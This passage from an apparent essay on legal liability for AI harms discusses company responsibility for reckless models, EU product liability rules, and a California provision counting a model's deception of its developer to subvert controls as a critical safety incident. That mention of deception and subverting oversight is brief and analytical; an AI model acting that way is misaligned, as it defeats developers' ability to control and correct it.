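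Yet a model's bad behaviour doesn't excuse the company that made it. An employer may have to pay for an employee's deliberate wrongdoing, and a company that trains a reckless model and leaves it connected to the internet has made two errors of its own. Singhal allows that a model can be a cause of harm, even an autonomous one, without being the sole author of its actions. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which Singhal cites, treat AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. In principle, a court applying these rules could find a product defective without deciding what the model was trying to do.

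The diagnosis matters more under other laws. According to Singhal, California's law on frontier AI counts it as a critical safety incident if a model, outside testing, deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If the developer decides that its model was mistaken rather than deceptive, that provision wouldn't apply, though another might. The developer usually has the best access to the evidence, but it also has an interest in finding that the model was mistaken.
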